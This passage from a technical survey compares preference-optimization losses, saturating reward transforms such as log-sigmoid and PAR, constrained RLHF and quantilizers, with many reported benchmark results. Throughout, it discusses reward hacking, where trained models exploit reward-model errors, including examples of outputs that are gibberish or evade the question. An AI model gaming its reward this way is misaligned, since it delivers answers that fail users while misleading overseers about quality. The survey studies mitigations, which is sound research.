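Papers that propose new methods often include IPO and SLiC as baselines, which allows a rough comparison on full-sized language models. Rashidinejad and Tian report such results, as do Yang and colleagues, *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The table shows some of these as win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and the score corrects for length. All six rows use versions of Llama-3-8B. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and "Instruct" models are Meta's finished chat models.

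| Source | Model and data | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Base, UltraFeedback | 18.2 | 14.4 | 12.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | Instruct, UltraFeedback | 40.3 | 35.6 | 26.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruct, UltraFeedback | 25.1 | 20.4 | 15.1 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Base, UltraFeedback | 22.5 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
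| Rashidinejad and Tian | Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 37.8 |

Across all four papers, IPO beat DPO in 3 of 13 combinations of model and data, and SLiC beat DPO in none of 9. Two of IPO's three wins came on HelpSteer2, which supplied about 7,000 pairs in the base setup, compared with about 61,000 from UltraFeedback. That fits the theory, since overfitting to individual labels should matter more when data is scarce, but two results can't establish it. These methods were also baselines in papers that promote other methods, and a win rate under an AI judge doesn't measure everything a finite target is meant to protect. Still, the results give little support to the expectation that IPO's better-behaved optimum will produce better answers by default.

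### A target margin inside a logistic loss

Some methods have a "target margin" and never stop pushing. Sun and colleagues write two of them, SimPO and ODPO (both from 2024), as a single loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − γ).

ODPO uses DPO's reward, β log(π / π_ref). SimPO drops the reference model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. In both, γ is the target for the reward gap, but training on a pair continues after the gap reaches it. The push at a gap of x is σ(γ − x), which is one half at the target and positive everywhere beyond it.

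| Reward gap x | Push with γ = 0 | Push with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

SimPO's target margin, γ, shifts the logistic curve to the right, so at every gap between the two answers' scores, the loss pushes harder to widen the gap than it would without a target. When raters are unanimous, the gap that minimizes the loss is still infinite. When they disagree, the best gap is finite but wider than their choices alone would justify. If 80% of them prefer one answer, the best gap is about 3.1 with γ = 2, compared with 1.4 with no target. SimPO's good results are therefore not evidence for saturation.

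Sun and colleagues' own method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target. It raises the target for pairs with a wide reward gap, which they treat as reliable, and lowers it for pairs with a narrow gap, which they treat as possible noise. A penalty limits how far the targets can move from a uniform value. They added this to SimPO and trained four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average score over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a 500-prompt benchmark also scored by an AI judge, rose from 44.1 to 47.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 40.2 to 46.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 24.7 with γ-PO and 23.1 with SimPO. γ-PO gives the largest targets to the pairs that the model already separates best, which is close to the opposite of stopping when a preference is satisfied.

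### One target for weak and strong preferences

One weakness of IPO is that, when each pair has one label, it assigns the same target to a near-tie and an obvious choice, whereas γ-PO sets a target for each pair. Rho (2025) argues in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that this shared target exaggerates preferences whose true reward gap is below βΔ = ½ and suppresses those above it.

Rho's alternative, MADPO, estimates the strength of each preference with a separate reward model. Let h be the reward gap that this model assigns to a pair. MADPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

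σ(c h) / σ(h),

where c is above 1 for narrow gaps and below 1 for wide ones. If the data contained both possible labels in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, this would move the best scaled margin of a close pair from h to c h. A gap of 0.5 with c = 3 would get a target of 1.5.

With one label per pair, however, the weight only makes the updates larger or smaller, and the margin that minimizes the loss is still infinite. When the reward model agrees with the label, σ(c h) and σ(h) both lie between ½ and 1, so MADPO can at most halve or double a pair's loss. For an obvious pair with h = 8 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.98, which reduces the loss by only 2%.

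Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had an AI judge compare the summaries on 1,000 held-out examples. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 65 to 68 points against IPO, depending on the sampling temperature. It led β-DPO, an earlier method that adapts β to each batch of pairs, by only 2 to 11 points.

An ablation tested the two halves of MADPO separately. Against the untrained model, DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45%. A version of MADPO that only damps the obvious pairs reached 48% to 52%, and one that only pushes harder on the close pairs reached 80% to 83%. Adding damping to the second version made a clear difference only when the model always chose its most probable next word, where it added 5.2 points. So most of the improvement over DPO came from pushing harder on the close pairs, with a small contribution from damping,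 the part that resembles saturation.

Deng and colleagues' AMaPO needs no reward model. It starts from SimPO and compares each pair's current reward gap with the average gap in the training batch. Pairs above the average get a target of zero, while pairs below it get a positive target that grows exponentially with the shortfall. For example, if the average gap and the standard deviation are both 1, and the scaling constant is 3 (the value that worked best in their tests on Llama-3-8B-Base), the loss pushes to widen the gap of a pair just above the average with a weight of 0.27. For a pair just below the average, the target is about 3 and the weight is 0.88. The weight drops abruptly at the average and then fades as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero. No pair is permanently finished either, because the average moves as the model improves, and a pair that was above it can fall below.

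On Llama-3-8B-Base, AMaPO won 26.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO. AMaPO eases off on well-ranked pairs by setting a zero target for those above the average. When Deng and colleagues removed that target, the base model's win rate fell to 22.3%, which eliminated nearly all of the lead over SimPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing it raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn dialogues, from 7.2 to 6.7.

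These designs also handle narrow gaps in opposite ways. MADPO and AMaPO push harder, on the assumption that the model has something left to learn, while γ-PO pushes less, on the assumption that the label is unreliable. Both can be right on different data. Rho used human comparisons of summaries, whereas Sun and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers. But since opposite rules both beat their baselines, a good result for an adaptive margin is weak evidence for any general rule about when to stop.

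### Designs that end the push on a pair

Of the recent designs, SLIME comes closest to a loss with a stopping point. It measures the margin as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. It sets a soft threshold at 1.0 and a hard limit at 1.5, where the chosen answer's tokens are on average about 4.5 times as probable as the rejected one's. The push on the margin is 1.19 at a margin of zero, 0.81 at the soft threshold and 0.22 just before the hard limit, where it drops to zero.

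SLIME combines this with two other terms. One constantly raises the probability of the chosen answer. The other penalizes very low probabilities for the rejected answer's tokens, so that the model doesn't unlearn ordinary language that appears in a bad answer. *SLIME* tests the combination on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, and DPO scored 5.15. SLIME also beat DPO on MT-Bench with the other two models, but with Llama3.2-3B it scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, 9.7 to 11.1.

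The Gemma3-4B ablations show where the gain came from.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the hard limit | 5.90 | 12.4 |
| Without the soft threshold | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the term for rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the term for the chosen answer | 5.21 | 11.1 |

Removing the hard limit from SLIME lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.25 points and its Arena-Hard score by an amount within the margin of error. Removing the term for the chosen answer, which keeps raising that answer's probability with no cutoff, lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.94 points, almost the whole lead over DPO. SLIME's result therefore mainly supports protecting the chosen answer's probability.

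Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, stops the push differently, by changing the labels during training. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded choice, and moves gradually towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the model. All labels move at the same speed, but the model learns faster from frequent comparisons. On a rare comparison, the label therefore adapts before the model has learned much, and the push fades. If the label adapts ten times as fast as the model learns from a pair, their equations imply that one vote can move an undecided model from 50% to at most 51.2%. On a frequent comparison, the model learns first, and its preference converges to the observed share of votes, as it would under the logistic loss.

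Rashidinejad and Tian's theorem covers a simple model with a separate parameter for each answer. Language-model datasets seldom repeat a comparison, so a comparison would presumably count as frequent only if similar pairs pushed the model in the same direction. Their test on Llama-3-8B still isolates the effect of the labels, because they also trained POWER, the same method with fixed labels. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

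| Model and data | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HelpSteer2 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Base, UltraFeedback | 22.5 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

The headline improvement of 13.0 points over DPO comes from the first row, where the changing labels account for only about 2 points. The rest comes from POWER, which drops the reference model, corrects for length and adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer. But the labels helped in all four setups, by 2.0 to 3.6 points, and on the base model with UltraFeedback they account for most of the gain over DPO. This is the most consistent benefit in these ablations from letting the push to widen the margin fade. POWER-DL removes that push where there is little evidence for a preference, but it doesn't limit the margin of a pair that the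 data supports well.

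## The case for capping the reward instead of the loss

A loss with a finite target limits how far one preference pair can move a model, but it doesn't cap the scores that a reward model gives to new answers. Other proposals therefore keep the preference loss unchanged and cap the reward. The reward model's score passes through a function that levels off, and reinforcement learning maximizes the result.

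Capping the reward is motivated by the idea that very high scores are the least trustworthy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of answers that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and checked how often proxy and gold agreed about answers that came up during reinforcement learning. The two agreed 75.9% of the time when every word of an answer was plausible in its context according to the proxy's training data. For other answers they agreed 58.1% of the time, not far above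 chance, and such answers became more common as training went on.

Capping the reward also gives developers a reason to keep the logistic loss for the reward model. The functions below convert a score gap into the probability that raters prefer one answer to another. This conversion works only if the gaps are log-odds, which they are with the logistic loss but not with the hinge loss. A developer who saturated the loss as well would have trouble deciding where the reward should level off.

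### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, began with the observation that any increasing function of the reward ranks answers in the same order. Preference data says which answers raters prefer, but it doesn't follow that the raw score is the right quantity to maximize. To choose between the candidates, they first defined the goal. Call an answer good if raters would prefer it to some acceptable reference answer to the same prompt. The aligned model should then give each answer a probability proportional to

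π_ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β).

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(u(y) / β), where u is whatever reward the developer uses. The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(y is good), and under the Bradley-Terry model this is

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer.

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies them by 1.01. A user would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

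The formula is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, applied to the gap between an answer and a fixed reference. Its slope therefore shrinks as the answer improves, in the same way that DPO's does, so training gains more from improving a poor answer than a good one.

The logarithm also changes what happens when developers add up several rewards. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while answer B has 45% and 99%. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for both answers, so training would reward them equally even though B is probably less helpful than the reference. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. If raters' judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given answer, these products are the chances that each answer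 beats the reference on both.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied β to compare models at equal distances from the reference model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also made the models less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models had encouraged. Fewer scores were very low or very high.

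The developer still has to choose the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a refusal won't do, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and set r_ref at the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. Neither choice requires a measure of true quality, but both define "good enough" relative to what the starting model can already do. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while the model still has a lot to learn, and if it is too high, the transformation stays nearly linear. Setting r_ref to zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward, as one would expect when scores have no common zero across prompts.

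### Preference as Reward

The log-sigmoid reward has a ceiling of zero but no floor, so a terrible answer can still produce an enormous negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), which is unrelated to the similarly titled 2023 paper on importance sampling, uses

r_RL = the average over m of σ(r − r_ref,m),

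where the r_ref,m are the scores of M answers that the reference model gave to the same prompt. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the new answer would beat a typical answer from the reference model.

Two design principles led to this shape: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. An early version of the paper listed a third, subtracting a reference score. The table shows how much one extra point of raw score adds to each reward when there is a single reference answer.

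| Raw score minus reference score | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

PAR and the log-sigmoid reward are much alike for answers that score above the reference. They differ below it, because PAR gives almost no incentive to improve the worst answers, where the log-sigmoid reward gives the most. Fu and colleagues reason that a model starts out scoring the same as its reference answers, where PAR is steepest, so it learns quickly from the first step.

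PAR is also related to IPO, since both maximize a win probability. But PAR uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, and it compares the policy's responses with responses from the reference model, while IPO compares them with responses in the data.

Fu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using about 33,000 filtered examples from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, trained a reward model of the same size that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, and ran PPO for one epoch with β = 0.005 and ten reference answers per prompt. They compared PAR with several other treatments of the reward, including min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, and clipping, which limits scores to within one standard deviation of the running average. The win rates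 below are against the fine-tuned model from before PPO, measured on AlpacaEval 2 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and a correction for length.

| Reward in PPO | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping | 0% |

A model that had learned nothing from PPO would score about 50%, so training on the raw reward made the model much worse. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way produced a meaningless string of technical-sounding words. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and never mentioned prices.

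The gap of 70 points reflects when the raw run ended more than how good the run was at its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint, and they see its main advantage as making the choice of checkpoint matter less. When they extended training to a second epoch, min-max scaling began to get worse while PAR held steady. A developer who evaluates often and stops training in time could get much of the same benefit from the raw reward.

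Subtracting the reference scores without applying the sigmoid did much worse than PAR, as did applying the sigmoid without subtracting them. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. The win rate tracked the reward model's estimate of how often the new answers would win until that estimate reached about 80%, and then fell. An estimate of 80% corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, so the estimate becomes unreliable while PAR is still rising, at a rate of 0.16 per point.

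A bounded reward doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. If one answer would beat the reference 98% of the time and another 99.9%, PAR's optimum at β = 0.005 multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 45, because their rewards differ by 0.019, nearly four times β. With the raw reward, the factor would have more than 250 digits. The cap greatly reduces the effect, but it still leaves a strong preference between two answers that the reward model barely distinguishes.

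### Why clipping failed

Clipping also gives the reward an upper limit, so its score of 0% looks like evidence against the first principle. Fu and colleagues don't explain the result, but the formula suggests that clipping fails because its limit rises with the model's scores. If μ is the running average of the scores and s their standard deviation, clipping replaces r with the nearest value between μ − s and μ + s. Suppose scores start around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 3. Once the model has learned to score around 6, the ceiling is 7 if s is still 1, and an answer that exploits the reward model to score 6.5 gets a higher reward than an honest one that scores 3. When Fu and colleagues instead capped scores at a fixed value, over-optimization eased, and it eased further as they lowered the cap.

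Min-max scaling also has a moving ceiling, yet it came second in the table. The slope probably explains the difference. Clipping keeps the slope at 1 inside the window, so β = 0.005 restrains the model as weakly as before. Min-max scaling divides the score by its range, so with a lowest score of −5 and a highest of 10, it has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 15. Consistent with this, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward also improved the win rate in their experiments.

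PAR also shrinks the slope, to 0.25 at most, so part of its success may come from a stronger effective β and not from levelling off. A stronger β doesn't explain all of it, though, because the run at β = 0.1 reached about the same proxy reward as PAR but had a consistently lower win rate.

### Training without a critic

PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The main model then learns from the difference between the reward and the prediction. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions poor, which makes the updates erratic and can wreck the model. Consistent with this, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. They also give a theorem that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, but with their γ of 0.999 that limit is a million,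 so the theorem explains little. A simpler explanation is that PAR keeps the one reward the critic has to predict, apart from small KL penalties, between 0 and 1.

If this were the full explanation, PAR should matter less for an algorithm with no critic, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each with the group's average. In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on Anthropic's helpfulness data with PPO, GRPO and A2C, a simpler method that, like PPO, uses a critic.

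Training on the raw reward often collapsed when the algorithm used a critic. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Under A2C, Gemma2-2B finished at 40% with the raw reward and about 74% with PAR. Under GRPO, which has no critic, neither reward led to collapse. The clearest over-optimization there was on Llama3.1-8B, whose win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, 84% to 81%.

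So a good part of PAR's advantage under PPO probably comes from protecting the critic, which has more to do with stable training than with saturation. The Llama result shows that a model can over-optimize without a critic, and that PAR still helps somewhat in that case. But GRPO also complicates the comparison with PPO, because it subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes much of the cap. Suppose three answers score 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. PAR gives them nearly equal rewards of 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997. GRPO converts these into −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, whereas it would have converted the raw scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model gets nearly as strong a push towards the highest score as it would with no cap. PAR still has an effect in groups that mix saturated answers with ordinary ones, because the saturated answers then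 have similar values after normalization.

The experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations. Testing a version of GRPO without the division would, because that version would have no critic and would keep the cap. The answer has some practical importance because GRPO and its variants are widely used. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes them as standard in post-training, and still uses preference reward models for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer.

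DPO did well throughout this second set. It ended at about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well ahead of GRPO with either reward, and at about 77% on Qwen3-4B-Base, ahead of A2C. All of these figures come from an AI judge, GPT-5-nano. Two of the researchers hand-rated 200 comparisons from a PAR run, and their ratings gave the trained model win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

### Stopping where true quality peaks

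Where a sigmoid levels off depends on the reference answers. One could instead find the score at which more reward stops helping and aim for exactly that score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call it the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a small test case in which GPT-2 had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two rewards scored each line, one for overlap with the line a person had written and one for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for human judgement. Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it, and the reward's value at the peak was its proxy point. Because the two rewards interact, they also fitted a surface to the average as a function of both rewards and found its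 highest point. The reward values there differed from the separate proxy points and made better targets.

The version that worked best minimizes the KL divergence from the original model while holding each average reward at a target, its proxy point. During training, each reward's weight rises while the average is below the target and can turn negative when the average is above it, which brings the reward back down. A second version only requires each reward to reach its target. Its weights can fall to zero but not below, so it can stop raising a reward but can't lower it, and the intent score drifted past its target. This version performed slightly worse. The two versions differ in the same way as the squared loss and the hinge, but they constrain the average reward instead of the margin of a pair.

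Both versions beat ordinary PPO, and the first held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower quality, while setting them 10% too high led it to optimize the rewards past the point where they were useful.

Finding the targets took ten training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the targets within a single run, periodically measuring true quality and moving them towards better results. This took much less computation and still worked well, but the search may have started close to a good answer because there were only two rewards and a small range of sensible targets. Both methods require the developer to measure true quality during training, for example by pausing to ask human raters. A developer who can do that could also stop training when the ratings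 fall, but early stopping can't give each reward its own stopping point, as the constraints do.

Dai and colleagues later ran this method as a baseline, starting from Alpaca-7B and using proxy reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Many different models have the same average proxy reward, so training can move from a good model to a bad one without changing that average. A target for the average also permits a mixture of dull answers and a few that exploit the reward model badly. PAR discourages this because it caps the reward for each answer.

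This result points to a weakness in any rule based only on the score. A high score is just a symptom of the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, and Dai and colleagues propose addressing those errors directly. Their method gives the lowest possible value to words that the reward model's training data doesn't support at that point in an answer, and leaves all other values unchanged, with no ceiling. It reached the highest gold reward with all three sizes of proxy. Dai and colleagues were testing their own method, and a gold reward model is more consistent than human judges, but the experiment is reasonable evidence that restricting the model to familiar answers is more useful than capping its score.

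Thresholds on averages are also common in safety training. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a limit, and a follow-up, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. Such methods use adjustable weights, and standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the models produced during training converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can average a large model's parameters this way. It instead uses a fixed penalty that switches on when the expected harm exceeds the limit, in effect a hinge on harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable weights but changes how they update so that the last model converges.

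### Floors for the secondary goals

SITAlign, the method of *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies thresholds while the model writes, with no further training. It is based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, and maximizes one main goal, such as helpfulness, subject to a minimum for each of the others, such as harmlessness. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next word, estimates the final rewards for each by having a baseline model finish the answer, and shifts the probabilities towards candidates that serve the main goal. A secondary goal gets weight only if it would otherwise miss its minimum.

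To set the floor for harmlessness, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each test prompt. They sorted the answers by harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers set the floor at −12. This takes far less work than locating a proxy point, since it needs a batch of labelled samples and no training runs. The method does require a quality with a natural threshold. Harmlessness more or less has one, but it is harder to say at what score an answer becomes helpful enough. The floor also applies to the expected score, so a model can meet it even if half its answers score −2 and the other half score −22.

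With GPT-4 again as the judge, SITAlign improved helpfulness by 22.3% over a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the goals, while meeting its floor for harmlessness. The weighted-sum method scored higher on harmlessness, as expected, because it keeps trading helpfulness for harmlessness even above that floor. Raising the floor made answers less helpful and, beyond a certain level, hardly more harmless. These results are good evidence for letting secondary goals saturate, but they have little bearing on over-optimization of the main goal, which SITAlign pursues without a ceiling. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing would reduce that over-optimization.

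### When a cap changes nothing

Developers often use a reward model without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores counts. If f is strictly increasing, f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b, so the same answer wins before and after the transformation. Both the log-sigmoid reward and PAR are strictly increasing in the raw score for a given prompt, and neither can therefore make best-of-N any safer. An answer that fools the reward model into a score of 50 still wins if its reward is 0.999… and the runner-up's is 0.99. (Computers do round. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the sigmoid of anything above about 6.2 comes out as exactly 1.)

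Applying any strictly increasing function to the reward also makes no difference when developers use a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers as a preference pair for DPO, because the labels stay the same and the loss doesn't use the scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between rewards does matter, because the objective trades the average reward against a KL penalty. But the function's effect on the optimum fades as β, the weight on that penalty, approaches zero and nearly all the probability moves to the top answer.

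A hard cap changes best-of-N because it creates ties. Suppose the cap is set at a score that 10% of the model's answers reach, and N is 64. At least one of the 64 answers will reach the cap 99.9% of the time. If the developer breaks ties at random, the user then gets a random answer from the model's top 10%, which is also how a quantilizer chooses. Without the cap, the winner would on average rank in the top 1.5%. The user loses some quality if the reward model ranks those top answers correctly, but is more likely to avoid its worst errors if it doesn't.

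With several rewards, though, a soft cap can matter if developers transform each reward before adding them up. Answers A and B from the earlier example have the same total raw score, but A has the higher total once each score is log-sigmoid transformed. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-N with up to 191 answers and found that selecting by the transformed sum produced answers that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than selecting by the raw sum. They credit this gain mainly to the better way of combining the two goals, because best-of-N stays close to the starting model and leaves little room for over-optimization.

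## The case for limiting the search instead of the objective

A developer who caps the reward has to know roughly where the scores stop being reliable. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed leaving the score as it is and limiting how selectively an agent may act on it. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the situation, weighted by their likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action in the distribution. In *New paper*, its announcement of the work, MIRI describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

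### A limit on unknown costs

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action's probability can rise by more than that factor:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

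expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

The designer doesn't need to know what c is, so c can stand for every harm that the utility function leaves out. Suppose the trusted distribution leads to a disaster once in a million actions, and let c be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. If disasters have nothing to do with the score, the risk stays at one in a million. A maximizer has no such limit, because if the top-scoring action is a disaster, it takes that action every time.

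Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a strategy raises some action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, all the harm might come from that action, and the guarantee fails. The agent therefore does best by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to that limit and dropping the rest, which is quantilizing. Adding a bonus for imitation to the score doesn't give the same protection if the agent then takes the single highest-scoring action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that with a continuum of possible actions, each one has probability zero under the demonstrations, so the possible harm from always taking one is unlimited.

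### A threshold reward with a vanishing penalty

A saturating reward can produce a quantilizer. Let the reward be 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other, and suppose a fraction q of the reference model's answers are acceptable. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of each acceptable answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales, so the share of acceptable answers becomes

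q e^(1/β) / (q e^(1/β) + 1 − q).

With q = 0.01, this share is 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05, only about one answer in five million is unacceptable. Since all acceptable answers have the same reward, their probabilities relative to each other never change. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches

π(y) = π_ref(y) / q for acceptable answers, and 0 for all others.

This is the reference model restricted to acceptable answers, which is exactly a quantilizer that treats the reference model as its trusted distribution.

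The result holds only if β approaches zero without reaching it. At β = 0, every distribution over acceptable answers earns the full reward, so training could settle on a single acceptable answer, and the limit on expected harm would be lost. With a fixed threshold, q also varies from prompt to prompt. If half of the reference model's answers to an easy prompt pass, expected harm can at most double, but if one in a million passes on a hard prompt, it can increase by a factor of a million. A quantilizer with a fixed q keeps this limit constant but accepts a lower standard on hard prompts.

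### The same kind of limit for best-of-N

Best-of-N selection can return a disastrous answer only if at least one of the N samples is disastrous. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the risk is at most N in a million. The same reasoning covers any non-negative measure of harm, because the winner can't be more harmful than all N samples combined. The limit holds for any rule that picks one of the N samples.

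The same limit applies to the probability of each individual answer, which best-of-N can raise to at most N times its probability under the reference model. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. All N samples rank below u with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has the density N u^(N−1), a formula that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also uses. This density equals N at the very top and is lower everywhere else, which gives the limit.

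Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore have the same limit of 100. The quantilizer always picks an output from the top 1%, while best-of-100 misses the top 1% about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

These limits are useful only if the reference model rarely produces bad answers. For example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank u up to the 95th percentile, and every answer above that is worthless because it exploits an error in the score.

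| Selection rule | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.07 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 |

The best quantilizer does better than the best choice of N, because best-of-N gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers, where the errors are. But the quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns only worthless answers. It is limited to returning them at most 100 times as often as the base rate, but the base rate is 5%, so the limit is above 100% and has no effect. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to preventing rare disasters than to fixing a reward model that often errs near the top of its range, which is the more common problem in preference training.

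### Corrupted rewards

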